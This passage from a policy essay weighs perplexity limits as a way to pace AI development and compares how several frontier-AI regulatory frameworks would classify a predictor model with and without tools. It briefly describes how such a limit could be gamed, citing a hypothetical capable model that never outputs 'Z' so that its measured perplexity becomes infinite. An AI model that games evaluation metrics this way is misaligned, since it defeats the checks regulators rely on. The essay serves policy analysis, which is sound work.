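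OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, with much of the gain due to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Perplexity has since improved a great deal, so a limit would restrict more now than it would have then.

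A perplexity limit could be very simple to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, highly capable model that never outputs the letter Z. If the test text contains a Z, the model gives the correct answer zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but might miss a subtler one.

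Even if companies reported perplexity honestly, their numbers would be hard to compare, because each company divides text into pieces in its own way. Suppose one model needs two bits to predict a four-letter piece, and another needs three bits to predict a six-letter piece. Both need half a bit per letter, so they predict equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second 8. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve this fairly easily with a shared dataset.

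Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about what companies would do during the delay. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them, and a company that later broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly. Existing models might also be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Larsen and colleagues still consider the proposal worth adopting, because even a temporary delay is useful and companies could add other limits later.

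If predictors are safer than agents, a perplexity limit restricts the wrong part of training. A company that reached the limit would have to stop making its model a better predictor but could keep rewarding it for what its outputs achieve, which is the kind of training under which the motivational claim fails. The limit would still slow the development of agents somewhat, because reinforcement learning usually starts from a predictor and is less effective when that predictor is weaker. But of two equally capable systems, the one that gained more of its ability from learning to predict would reach the limit first.

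Perplexity also measures how well a model imitates ordinary text, which Scientist AI is not supposed to do. A model trained on contextualised records could be excellent at judging whether statements are true and still be bad at predicting the next word in a newspaper. Its developers would have to agree on another test before anyone could meaningfully apply the limit to it.

### The same predictor under each framework

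The table is for a test predictor that used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. "Unchanged" means adding a command line does not by itself change the class.

| Framework | No tools | With a command line | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's thresholds | High or Critical, depending on tests that may include tools | Unchanged | Influence through readers |
| Google DeepMind's thresholds | Above a threshold if it can give dangerous help or manipulate people | Unchanged | Forecasts that cause harm without manipulation |
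| Anthropic's policy | Depends on the argument in a Risk Report | The argument has to change | Connections that customers add later |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Frontier model | Unchanged, but it can cause more kinds of catastrophe | Bank runs, and capable models that needed less computing power |
| EU rules | Presumed to have systemic risk | Unchanged, with more affordances to assess | Readers who aren't registered users |
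| Aguirre's scheme | Permitted with strong safeguards, if within the limits on computing power | Prohibited | Harm from passive systems, except where he makes exceptions |
| Levels of autonomy | Not an agent, or level 1 | Level 1 to 5, depending on the user's role | Harm that requires no autonomy |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Very probably banned | Banned | Dangerous narrow systems |
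| Perplexity limit | Over the limit if it predicts text too well | Unchanged | Reinforcement learning and tools |

Classifying a model the same way regardless of which tools it is connected to is prudent when the danger is theft, because a thief could add a command line as easily as a customer could. But it gives developers no reason to leave tools off. A regulator could base security requirements for the stored parameters on the model's capability, and oversight requirements for a deployed system on its connections. A customer who added a command line would then need a new assessment, even if someone else had trained the model.

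Under any of these frameworks, a predictor's classification hardly depends on how the developer selected it. Two predictors could have the same capabilities, computing power, tools and perplexity even if one was trained only on a fixed record of the past and the developer chose the other over rival versions because its published forecasts came true. An assessor following the EU's code might notice a difference in their propensities, but would need the training records to be sure, including the developer's rule for choosing which version to keep.
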